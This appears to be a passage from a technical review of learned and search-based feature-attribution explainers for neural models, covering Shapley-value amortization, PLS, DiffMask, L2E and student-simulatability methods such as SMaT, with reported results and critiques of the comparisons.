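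Mixing the learned explanations with sampled estimates worked better than replacing them. On News and Toxigen, the sampled estimates were less accurate than the learned ones, so replacing the learned ones increased the error, but mixing the two still reduced it. Using the extra computation on only 20% of inputs consistently improved the worst explanations.

These tests covered Shapley values on tabular and text data, with no images and no gradient baseline. The method also needs sampled estimates that are good enough to train the error predictor, and it would miss any error that both kinds of explanation share.

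### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer learned estimators come close to reference Shapley values on many tabular datasets, although several explain only models built for the purpose. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, a predictive model that scores each feature and adds up the scores to make its prediction. A FastSHAP-style loss trains the scores to be the model's own Shapley values. In experiments with 25 tabular datasets and with CIFAR-10 images, ViaSHAP's scores were more accurate than FastSHAP's.

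The comparison is uneven, though, because the model being explained was always a ViaSHAP model. FastSHAP had to learn from outside the Shapley values that ViaSHAP was trained to compute as part of its prediction. ViaSHAP also can't explain a model that someone else has already trained. ShapPFN, from *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), applies ViaSHAP's idea to a model pretrained to make predictions on new tables. Its scores agreed with KernelSHAP's at $R^2 = 0.96$, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it was more than 1,000 times faster.

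For explainers of ordinary models, the best recent figures come from an audit of explanations for fraud analysts and similar users. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained FastSHAP-style explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they replace missing features. When zeros replaced the missing features, the explainer's most important feature matched that of a KernelSHAP reference computed with many samples about 90% of the time. A mismatch rate of about 10% may be acceptable for monitoring a system, but it is high when each explanation supports a decision about one person.

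Agreement with KernelSHAP is weak evidence of accuracy unless KernelSHAP was run with enough samples. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computed near-exact values for a special class of text models and checked KernelSHAP against them. With 1,000 samples per text, KernelSHAP's largest error on a text was typically 10% to 43% of the largest attribution, depending on the dataset. For images, a good reference still takes a lot of computation. *FW-Shapley* (2025), which trains an explainer for a weighted form of Shapley values, describes exact values as impractical for high-dimensional data and uses inclusion scores instead.

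A FastSHAP network needs every input to have the same layout, which rules out many physical simulations, where the measuring points move from one sample to the next. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to remove this restriction. On a simulation of spreading heat, a single trained explainer gave results comparable to those of a recent sampling method on both an 8 × 8 and a 16 × 16 grid.

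### Exact values and faithfulness

Even an explainer with no error at all would inherit the limits of Shapley values. Three simple functions have the same exact Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ when zeros replace removed features:

| Function | Shapley values | Erasure, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where either feature is enough | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, where each contributes half | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
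| $x_1 x_2$, where both are necessary | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

Erasure can distinguish these functions but Shapley values can't, because a single score per feature doesn't show how features combine. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that explaining more complex functions also requires scores for interactions.

Another problem is that even exact Shapley values depend on the rule for removing features. Suppose a target model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. At $(1, 1)$, replacing missing features with zeros gives Shapley values of $(1, 0)$. The rule that FastSHAP's surrogate approximates gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, because either feature determines the other, so knowing either one raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

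If faithfulness means reporting what the model relied on, $(1, 0)$ is the better answer, since the model never uses $x_2$. But getting that answer requires running the model on inputs such as $(0, 1)$, which never occur in the data and on which a real network may behave erratically. Jethani and colleagues present their surrogate as a way to measure the information each feature carries, which is useful for some purposes but differs from what the model relied on. A FastSHAP network could match that measure perfectly and still credit a feature the target model ignores.

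*ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes the separation further by estimating SHAP scores without access to the target model. An estimator that uses only the data and the predictions must give the same explanation for any two models that make the same predictions, even if the models use different features.

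## Text classifiers: a trained explainer against a search for each input

With enough computation, anyone could work out FastSHAP's target scores separately for each input. Explanations of text classifiers, which often take the form of a short list of words, offer the same choice. A researcher can train an explainer on many texts or search for the best words in each text from scratch. On the training goal itself, a perfect search can't lose. For any loss $\ell$ and any explainer $E_\phi$,

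$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_e\, \ell(e;\, x, f)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(E_\phi(x);\, x, f\big)\Big]$$

because the left side uses the best explanation $e$ for each text, while the explainer has to serve every text with one set of parameters. Real searches are far from perfect, though, since a 120-word passage has about $10^{16}$ subsets of 12 words. The loss is also only a substitute for faithfulness, so the explanation with the lowest loss may not be the most faithful one.

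### Six datasets and a classifier trained on masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argued for searching. They explained BERT classifiers on 500 test texts from each of six datasets. The texts ranged from film-review sentences of about 11 words (SST-2) to clinical-trial reports of about 480 (Evidence Inference). When a document came with a question or claim, the methods could remove words only from the document.

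Each explanation selected 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words in the input. The classifier received only the selected words in the sufficiency test, and everything except those words in the comprehensiveness test. Hase and colleagues averaged each score over the four percentages.

Both scores run the classifier on masked text, which an ordinary classifier has never seen. Hase and colleagues object to this for a different reason from Hooker and colleagues. For any one trained model, they argue, removing the words is clearly what caused the output to drop. But the model's response to masked text depends on its random starting weights and training settings, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Their example is a classifier trained only on single words. Erasing the word leaves only a mask token, so every explanation depends on the classifier's output for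 a token it never saw in training.

Their remedy, *Counterfactual Training*, adds a masked copy of each text to every training batch, with the same label and a random 5% to 50% of the words left visible. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average. When they removed random words from test texts, the retrained classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. Unlike EVAL-X, which is a separate network, this approach scores the explanations on the model they are meant to explain. But it requires retraining that model, so it can't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

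Hase and colleagues also compared five removal rules on ordinary classifiers. The best were replacing a word with the mask token and blocking the network's attention to it. Averaging over plausible replacement words, the rule that Covert and colleagues favour in principle, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. But the comparison was uneven because, to save computation, Hase and colleagues tested the averaging rule with one random mask per text, while they took a majority vote over ten for the other rules.

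### Parallel Local Search

Parallel Local Search, or PLS, is the method that Hase and colleagues recommend. To find the best set of $k$ words with 1,000 runs of the classifier, it works as follows:

1. Draw ten random sets of $k$ words and score each one by running the classifier.
2. From each set, propose a neighbour by swapping one selected word for an unselected one. If any of the ten searches has already tried that set, keep swapping until a new one turns up.
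3. Score the new set, and move to it only if it is better than the current one.
4. Repeat until each search has used its 100 runs, then return the best set found.

The score in these steps is the same sufficiency or comprehensiveness score that the experiment reports at the end, so PLS optimises the measure used to judge it. Random Search also does this, by drawing sets at random and keeping the one that scores best.

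LIME and integrated gradients each produce a single ranking of the words without computing either score. Anchors, from LIME's inventors, searches for a set of words that nearly always leads to the same prediction when the other words change.

### The comparison at equal compute

Each method had about 1,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. The table gives the results for classifiers with Counterfactual Training, in percentage points. Each cell shows the sufficiency gap (lower is better), then comprehensiveness (higher is better).

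| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Integrated gradients | Random Search | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.1 / 75.3 | 31.0 / 48.9 | 32.9 / 43.2 | 15.4 / 84.6 | 14.2 / 86.2 |
| BoolQ | −1.6 / 36.3 | 6.1 / 15.5 | 9.1 / 12.2 | −2.5 / 31.6 | −3.5 / 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −14.9 / 34.0 | 3.0 / 13.9 | −3.0 / 20.9 | −12.7 / 26.5 | −20.3 / 38.7 |
| FEVER | 0.4 / 22.1 | 6.4 / 11.9 | 5.0 / 13.7 | −1.2 / 18.8 | −3.7 / 24.1 |
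| MultiRC | −5.9 / 28.6 | 3.3 / 14.6 | 4.7 / 11.8 | −6.0 / 22.2 | −9.8 / 27.0 |
| SST-2 | 5.9 / 45.8 | 17.7 / 24.2 | not reported | 2.7 / 49.0 | 2.7 / 49.3 |

PLS was the only method that consistently beat Random Search. Its largest leads over the second-best method were 5.4 points for sufficiency (on Evidence Inference) and 17 points for comprehensiveness (on BoolQ with ordinary classifiers). Integrated gradients did badly even with 498 steps along its path, more than it normally needs, so a lack of compute can't explain the result. The plain gradient did even worse, with a comprehensiveness of 5.8 on SNLI, but Hase and colleagues summed the derivatives over each word's embedding, so positive and negative values could cancel.

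On SST-2, PLS almost exactly matched an exhaustive search. This was a fairly easy test, because a ten-word sentence has at most 252 subsets of any one size, so a search that never repeats a subset can check them all within 1,000 runs.

LIME and PLS had equal budgets only for a single size of explanation. LIME used one ranking for all four sizes, while PLS ran a new search for each, so PLS used about four times as much compute in total. Hase and colleagues also report results with 250 runs per size, which makes the totals equal. In those results, search methods won 15 of 24 comparisons with LIME and lost 8. Seven of the losses were on comprehensiveness, and some were large. For example, LIME scored 28.6 on MultiRC and PLS scored 17.5.

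The negative sufficiency scores in the table show another problem. On Evidence Inference, the classifier was 20 points more confident when it saw only the words PLS had selected than when it saw the whole report. PLS had evidently left out the words that counted against the prediction. Leaving them out improves the sufficiency score, even though it overstates how confident the classifier was on the whole report.

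### The learned explainer that dropped out

Hase and colleagues left learned explainers out of their comparison. A footnote says that in early experiments a "parametric model" (their term for an explainer with shared parameters) performed far worse than the other methods that score individual words. The paper's supplement compares the parametric model instead with Gradient Search, which uses gradient descent to adjust a separate set of word scores for each text. They did not find the parametric model's poor performance very surprising, since a single model would have to learn to explain every text well.

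The footnote reports no scores and omits the dataset, the explainer's size, the number of training texts and the amount of tuning. If the claim is right, the explainer was very poor, because Gradient Search lost to LIME in 19 of the 20 comparisons in the main results. But a badly tuned explainer would give the same result. The footnote is a reason to expect difficulty with learned explainers for text, but it is too little evidence to show that they are worse in general.

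### DiffMask and the counted digits

A year earlier, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, had argued that searching for each input produces misleading explanations even when the search is perfect. In their example, a network takes a row of digits and predicts whether it contains more 8s than 1s. Given 8, 8, 8, 1, 5, the network outputs yes. An exact search for the smallest set of digits that preserves this answer returns a single 8, even though the network had to count all the 8s and the 1 to reach it. They call this *hindsight bias*, meaning that a digit can turn out to be removable although the network did not have that information when it processed the row.

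Comprehensiveness would not fix the problem in this example. Removing two of the 8s leaves a tie and changes the answer, so the search would select 8s. It would never select the 1, because removing it only strengthens the evidence for yes.

DiffMask, their alternative, is a set of small networks that read the target model's own hidden states, layer by layer. At each layer, one of them votes on whether to keep each word. A single vote against a word is enough to mask it, and a learned vector $b$ then takes its place:

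$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. Training over the dataset $D$ minimises the number of words kept, subject to a limit $m$ on how far the output may move:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b}\; \sum_{x \in D} \#\{i : z_i \neq 0\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_\star\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big] \le m \;\text{ for every } x$$

where $D_\star$ measures the difference between the two outputs. In practice, the limit becomes a penalty whose weight training adjusts as it goes. During training, each $z_i$ is a random value between 0 and 1, a relaxation like L2X's except that it often returns exactly 0. A word's final score is the probability that its $z_i$ is not zero.

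The digit network made it possible to check explanations against a known answer. Its first stage marks the digits that the question asks about, and its second stage counts them. A correct attribution to the states between the two stages should therefore give equal credit to every 8 and every 1, and none to the other digits. De Cao and colleagues measured each method's distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. (Crediting just one of three equally important digits gives 0.32.)

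| Method | Distance from the known answer |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Per-sample information bottleneck, which adds noise to each input | 0.18 |
| Exact erasure search | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |

In this test, DiffMask's explanations were more accurate because of a restriction that made it worse at its own objective, which is to keep as few digits as possible. The single 8 meets that objective better than DiffMask's answer does. DiffMask keeps the other digits because its small shared networks select digits using states that the target model computed before it had counted anything. When De Cao and colleagues removed these networks and optimised the masks separately for each input, the results resembled erasure again.

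The search is also hard. On film-review sentences of up to 25 words, the separate optimisation found an exact optimum only 33% of the time.

Hase and colleagues reply that if the best solution to a problem is unsatisfactory, the objective is at fault, not the search. They point out that De Cao and colleagues never formally define what it means for a model to "use" a feature, and suggest that a search could optimise such a definition once someone has one. This seems right. DiffMask both shared parameters across inputs and limited the explainer to what the model had computed so far, and the digit test can't separate the effects of these two changes. But the reply also weakens the case for PLS, because all of its wins are on objectives that fail the digit test.

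The evidence from real classifiers is weaker, because nobody knows which words the model actually used and the comparisons are single examples. On a question about where a football team practised before the Super Bowl, exact erasure kept little besides the answer. It discarded the question, which a working model can't have done without. Integrated gradients spread its scores over the text without a clear pattern, possibly because an all-zero baseline suits word embeddings badly. DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practice" and the names that could have been answers.

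When DiffMask masked 46% of the words, a BERT sentiment classifier's F1 score barely changed (from 37.9% to 38.3%), though individual predictions could still have changed in both directions. The study does not compare DiffMask with LIME.

### Learning to imitate LIME

An explainer can also learn to copy an existing explanation method instead of optimising its own goal. *Learning to Explain: Generating Stable Explanations Fast* (Situ, Zukerman and colleagues, 2021) presented L2E, which trains a small transformer on explanations produced by another method. The transformer receives the text and the target model's predicted label. (L2X and LTX come from different papers that are also titled "Learning to Explain", with different subtitles.)

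Situ and colleagues suspected that the exact scores from methods such as LIME were too erratic to copy, so L2E learns coarser targets. One version learns which word in each pair has the larger score. If the original method gives words $i$ and $j$ the scores $w_i$ and $w_j$, and L2E gives them $v_i$ and $v_j$, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \frac{e^{v_k}}{e^{v_i} + e^{v_j}}$$

where $k$ is whichever of the two words has the larger $|w|$. Another version sorts words into five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive, which takes less computation on long texts.

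The table compares four of the six methods Situ and colleagues tested with L2E's copies of them. The first two columns show how often the target model gave the same label when given only the top 30% of words. The third shows how much the top words of similar news articles overlapped, which is their measure of stability. Each cell gives the original method's result first and the copy's second.

| Method copied | News, same label (%) | Film reviews, same label (%) | News, overlap (%) |
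|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100 → 96 | 86 → 81 | 8.2 → 12.4 |
| Occlusion | 94 → 89 | 88 → 83 | 7.2 → 9.0 |
| Gradient | 89 → 91 | 73 → 66 | 7.2 → 10.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 79 → 89 | 34 → 70 | 7.5 → 12.8 |
| Random words | 60 | 37 | 6.2 |

The copies of LIME and occlusion were slightly less faithful than the originals. The copy of Kernel SHAP was much better than the original on film reviews, where the original did no better than random words. Situ and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP's 1,000 samples per text were too few. Training on many noisy explanations probably averaged out some of the noise, as in stochastic amortization. Training a copy can therefore reduce a method's random errors, but it can't correct errors that the method makes consistently.

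L2E's explanations were more alike across similar texts in most comparisons, but this result is harder to interpret because an explainer that always picked "great" and "awful" would also be very stable. L2E has no access to the target model's internals, so it can't detect when the model processes two similar texts differently for a reason that the label doesn't reveal.

Another experiment used film reviews in which people had highlighted the words that justified each label. Situ and colleagues trained the classifier to predict "neutral" when those words were masked, so that it would have to rely on them. On positive reviews, L2E's copy of occlusion found 92% of the highlighted words, while occlusion itself found 42%. However, only 10% of the words the copy selected were highlighted ones, compared with 9% for occlusion. These averages suggest that the copy found more highlighted words mainly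 by selecting about twice as many words.

L2E explained 100 of these reviews in 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for the gradient, 90 for LIME, 131 for occlusion and 649 for Kernel SHAP. It was faster than the gradient because its network was smaller than the classifier. These times exclude training L2E and producing the explanations it learned from.

### How large the gap is

Shapley values allow a more direct comparison, because the trained explainer and the per-input method estimate the same numbers. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) trained a BERT model to predict the Shapley values of words in restaurant reviews (Yelp) and in pairs of sentences (MNLI). The training targets came from a slow but fairly stable sampling method that averages over 25 random orders of the words. The table shows how closely each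 method's ranking of words agreed with the ranking from this sampling method, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI | Time per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 | 3.5 s |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 | 33 s |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 | 123 s |
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 | under 0.05 s |
| Reference method, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 | 184 s |

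The trained explainer easily beat KernelSHAP at 200 samples. That setting is common, but two KernelSHAP runs with it on the same Yelp review produced rankings with an agreement of only 0.16. At 8,000 samples, KernelSHAP was better on both Yelp and MNLI. The explainer did worse on MNLI, where it had fewer than 10,000 texts with reference values, than on Yelp, where it had 25,000. Yang and colleagues also masked the words each method ranked highest. The classifier's accuracy fell more with the explainer's ranking than with KernelSHAP's at 200 samples, but less than with KernelSHAP's at 2,000.

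They also adapted FastSHAP to text, but its agreement with the reference was only 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. Memory limits had restricted it to 32 masked copies per text during training, so these scores provide little evidence about FastSHAP's objective. They show how easily a learned explainer can fail on text for practical reasons, which may also have happened in Hase and colleagues' early trials.

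Starting a short search from the trained explainer's scores closes some of the gap. With two random word orders, this raised agreement with the Yelp reference from 0.52 to 0.64. With five orders, it raised agreement only from 0.69 to 0.71. In the Yelp example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, adding sampled estimates to a learned explanation cut its squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. AHA, which trains on the insertion and deletion scores, also refines its explanations at test time.

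## Explanations trained to teach a student model

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the scores that Hase and colleagues' searches optimise, both require running a classifier on text with words removed. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) proposed a simulatability test that leaves the text intact. A *student* model learns to imitate the target model, called the *teacher*, from examples of its predictions. Some students also receive an explanation with each example.

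Pruthi and colleagues compare a student model learning from explanations to a person applying to graduate school. The applicant can guess at the committee's standards by studying past applications and decisions, and should guess better after also reading the committee's reasons. A reason such as "we received far too many applications" would not help, because it doesn't reveal those standards.

### Explanations in training, none in the test

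The student trains on the teacher's predictions and never sees the true labels. Its score is the *simulation accuracy*, the share of unseen texts on which it gives the same label as the teacher:

$$A(S, f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{S(x) = f(x)\}\big]$$

An explanation method's value is the gain over a student that trained without explanations. During the test, every student receives only the text.

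The student therefore has to learn from explanations that it won't have later, and Pruthi and colleagues used two methods for this. *Attention regularisation* works on students with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when the network combines information from the text. It adds a term to the loss that pulls these weights towards the words the explanation highlighted. *Multitask learning* trains the student to predict both the label and the highlighted words, with most of the network shared between the two tasks.

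The first check used human explanations, which were passages that people had marked in film reviews as supporting their verdict. Attention regularisation on these passages raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200. The more words Pruthi and colleagues unmarked at random, the lower the student's accuracy tended to be (a correlation of −0.72).

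### Seven attribution methods as teaching aids

The teacher in the main experiment was a BERT sentiment classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb film reviews. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the top 10% of the words in every review, with little overlap between methods. LIME and integrated gradients had only 16% of their words in common, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The table shows simulation accuracy for two of the four kinds of student. The BERT student learned through attention regularisation. The LSTM student, an older kind of network, had no attention mechanism and used multitask learning. Layer conductance applies the idea of integrated gradients to units inside the network.

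| Explanation | BERT, 1,000 reviews (%) | BERT, 2,000 reviews (%) | LSTM, 8,000 reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 87.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 92.4 | 86.9 |
| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 87.3 |
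| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 88.3 |

The teacher's attention weights helped most, followed by integrated gradients and layer conductance. LIME and plain gradients were about as useful to the BERT student as no explanation at all. Attention also came first for the LSTM student, which has no attention, so regularisation acting on the student's attention can't fully explain its lead. Across all pairs of student designs and learning methods, the rankings agreed moderately, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.52 (1 means the same order).

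Some of the larger gains depend little on what the explanations contain. With 4,000 reviews, attention raised the LSTM's accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%, but random words raised it to 75.8%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore required no information about the teacher, perhaps because a poorly trained student benefits from almost any extra task.

LIME also had a small budget of two samples per token. IMDb reviews average about 280 words, so a typical review got fewer than 600 samples, compared with the roughly 1,000 that Hase and colleagues allowed. Yet with the same teacher, LIME ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because LIME learns from perturbed texts much like the ones those scores use. Integrated gradients ranked fourth on both. Whether LIME or integrated gradients ranks higher therefore depends on whether explanations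 are scored by masking or by teaching a student. Attention did well on both measures.

A smaller trial with 30 crowdworkers as students found no significant differences between explanation types. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) has since adapted the automated test to translation models.

### Trivial protocols

Withholding explanations from the test was a response to the earlier design in *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which also measured explanations by how well a second model recovers the classifier's label. In that design, the explainer picks a few words from the document, and a simple linear model, the "layperson", sees only those words during the test and guesses the label from them. The share of guesses that match the classifier's label is the *communication success rate*.

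Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together to raise this rate. The risk, as with L2X, is that the explainer will simply encode the label in the tokens it picks, which they call a trivial protocol. For example, it might pick a full stop whenever the label is positive and a comma whenever it is negative.

The explainer's training included three precautions. The explainer couldn't pick any of 127 stopwords (common words such as "the"). By the end of training, it received the classifier's label only 20% of the time. It was also trained to predict an average of the classifier's hidden states, to tie it to the classifier's own processing.

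Two people and a linear model then guessed the classifier's labels on 200 examples from IMDb and 200 from SNLI. The SNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The SNLI explanations consisted of words from the first sentence, and the guessers saw the second sentence in full.

| Explanation | IMDb, people (%) | IMDb, linear model (%) | SNLI, people (%) | SNLI, linear model (%) |
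|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Erasure | 89.3 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Attention | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Jointly trained explainer | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

The trained explainer did best on film reviews, using fewer than three words per review on average. On SNLI, the student model was right 93.5% of the time with the explainer's words, but people did worse with them than with the words chosen by any other method. The 35-point gap between the student model and people suggests that training had turned ordinary words into a code, which a ban on stopwords can't prevent. Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task calls for more sophisticated explainers.

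The experiments did not include LIME, and they used an unusual version of erasure. It blanks the word with the most attention, reruns the classifier and repeats, without measuring how much the output changes. Because it chooses words by attention, its scores are close to attention's, and they are little evidence about ordinary erasure.

Withholding explanations at test time removes most of the incentive to encode the label in them. During training the student already has the teacher's label, so an encoded copy adds nothing, and at test time the student has no explanation to decode. Pruthi and colleagues tried a code that highlights the first 10% of the words in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. This code would earn a perfect score in Treviso and Martins' game, but it lowered the BERT student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8% with 1,000 reviews, presumably because it taught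 the student to concentrate on opening words. The LSTM with 4,000 reviews is again an exception. The code raised its accuracy to 77.4%, much as random words did.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains student models that receive explanations with unseen inputs too. Explanations that encode the teacher's answers could therefore raise the student's score. Withholding explanations at test time protects against this.

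### SMaT: training the explainer on the student's results

Pruthi and colleagues ended by suggesting that an explainer could learn from the student's results. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), including Pruthi and Martins, built such an explainer in *Learning to Scaffold*. Their method, Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), leaves the teacher unchanged and consists of two nested optimisation problems.

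The inner problem is to train the student while the teacher's explainer $E_\phi$ stays fixed:

$$\theta^*(\phi),\, \psi^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta, \psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{train}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x), f(x)\big) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E_\psi(S_\theta, x),\, E_\phi(f, x)\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ penalises differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student has its own explainer, with parameters $\psi$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ penalises differences between its explanations and the teacher's. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$.

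The outer problem is to choose the explainer whose student does best on other examples, where it gets no explanations:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{other}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

An exact solution would mean training a new student for every small change to the explainer and differentiating through all of its training steps. SMaT looks only one step ahead:

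1. The student and its explainer take one ordinary training step, using explanations from the current $E_\phi$.
2. The student takes a further trial step.
3. SMaT measures how well the trial student imitates the teacher on the other examples, and computes how a small change in $\phi$ would have altered that result.
4. SMaT updates $\phi$, discards the trial step, and continues with the same student.

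The calculation in step 3 shows what the explainer learns. With learning rate $\eta$, the trial step is

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big)$$

and only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ depends on $\phi$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the outer loss at $\tilde\theta$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}}{\partial \phi} = -\eta\beta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \phi}\Big[g^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\Big]$$

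with $g$ held fixed. Lowering the outer loss therefore means raising the product in brackets, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. SMaT favours explanations that push the student in the direction that training on the other examples would have pushed it. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can miss explanations whose benefit appears later.

### An explainer made of 48 weights

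A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights over the words. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually average the heads or pick one. SMaT learns how to combine them. For each head $h$, it averages the raw attention scores over all positions in the text to get one score per word, $s^h$, and then computes

$$E_\phi(f, x) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h\, s^h\Big), \qquad \lambda = \text{sparsemax}(\phi)$$

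Sparsemax converts $\phi$ into weights that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero.

The IMDb teacher was a small ELECTRA model with 12 layers of four attention heads, so the learned explainer has 48 parameters, one per head. It can return only blends of the teacher's attention scores, so it needs access to the target model's internals. It is much smaller than a masking network or FastSHAP.

Training starts with equal weights on all heads, so the initial explainer is identical to the baseline that averages over all heads. Any difference between SMaT and that baseline therefore comes from learning the weights.

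### Results on reviews, images and translations

These are the median simulation accuracies of five IMDb students per setting:

| Explanation | 500 reviews (%) | 1,000 reviews (%) | 2,000 reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Gradient norm | 81.7 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
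| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

A student trained on 500 reviews with SMaT's explanations did better than one trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. Learning the weights of the attention heads, rather than averaging all heads equally, raised the score by 8.5 points at 500 reviews and 2.8 points at 2,000. At the largest training size, however, averaging only the last layer's heads came within 1.4 points of SMaT. Integrated gradients helped only at 500 reviews.

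The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where the teacher was a vision transformer. With 2,250 training images, the student's accuracy was 81.2% without explanations, 80.2% with integrated gradients, 82.5% with the all-heads average and 83.1% with SMaT. With 9,000 images, it was 85.2% without explanations, 85.9% with the all-heads average and 86.0% with SMaT.

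In the third task, the teacher estimated the quality of machine translations, and the score was the correlation between the student's estimates and the teacher's. Here the gradient norm, which needs no training, did about as well as SMaT:

| Explanation | 2,100 examples | 4,200 examples | 8,400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| Gradient norm | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
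| Integrated gradients | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.704 |
| Attention, all heads | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| SMaT | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.856 |

Fernandes and colleagues attribute the gradient norm's lead at 8,400 examples to which examples the students happened to receive, and the results of the five students do overlap. But students trained with gradient norm explanations did better than students trained without explanations at every training set size. Fernandes and colleagues nonetheless write in their discussion that gradient explainers always made students worse on this task, which is true only of gradient × input and integrated gradients.

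SMaT's results also depend heavily on sparsemax. When Fernandes and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary softmax, which gives every head some weight, SMaT's correlation at 4,200 examples fell from 0.863 to 0.744, which is lower than with no explanations.

### Closeness to human explanations

Fernandes and colleagues also tested plausibility, which SMaT does not train for. On film reviews with human highlights, they measured how often each method ranked a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one. Random guessing would score 0.5. SMaT scored 0.73, the all-heads average 0.68, the gradient norm 0.65 and integrated gradients 0.53. The best single head scored 0.75, but finding it required the human highlights.

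On translations with errors, SMaT and the gradient norm again scored almost the same. For words in the source sentence, SMaT scored 0.66 and the gradient norm 0.67. For words in the translation, SMaT scored 0.60 and the gradient norm 0.59.

CIFAR-100 has no human highlights, so three volunteers ranked four explanations of each image by how closely they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. SMaT came first with a rating of 4.3 on TrueSkill, a system for ranking game players, followed by the all-heads average (0.7), integrated gradients (−2.1) and gradient × input (−2.7). The volunteers were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, but the explanations were unlabelled and in random order. The preference for SMaT is clear, but it comes from only three people and concerns how sensible the maps look.

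### Was the comparison with gradients fair?

In every setting, the student's explainer was built from attention. A student learning from SMaT had to match one blend of attention scores with another, while one learning from integrated gradients had to use its attention to reproduce a gradient map. The experiments also appear to use the same pretrained model for teacher and student, which would make the teacher's attention patterns particularly easy to copy. Pruthi and colleagues guarded against both problems by including students with other architectures and one with no attention, but SMaT has not been tested this way.

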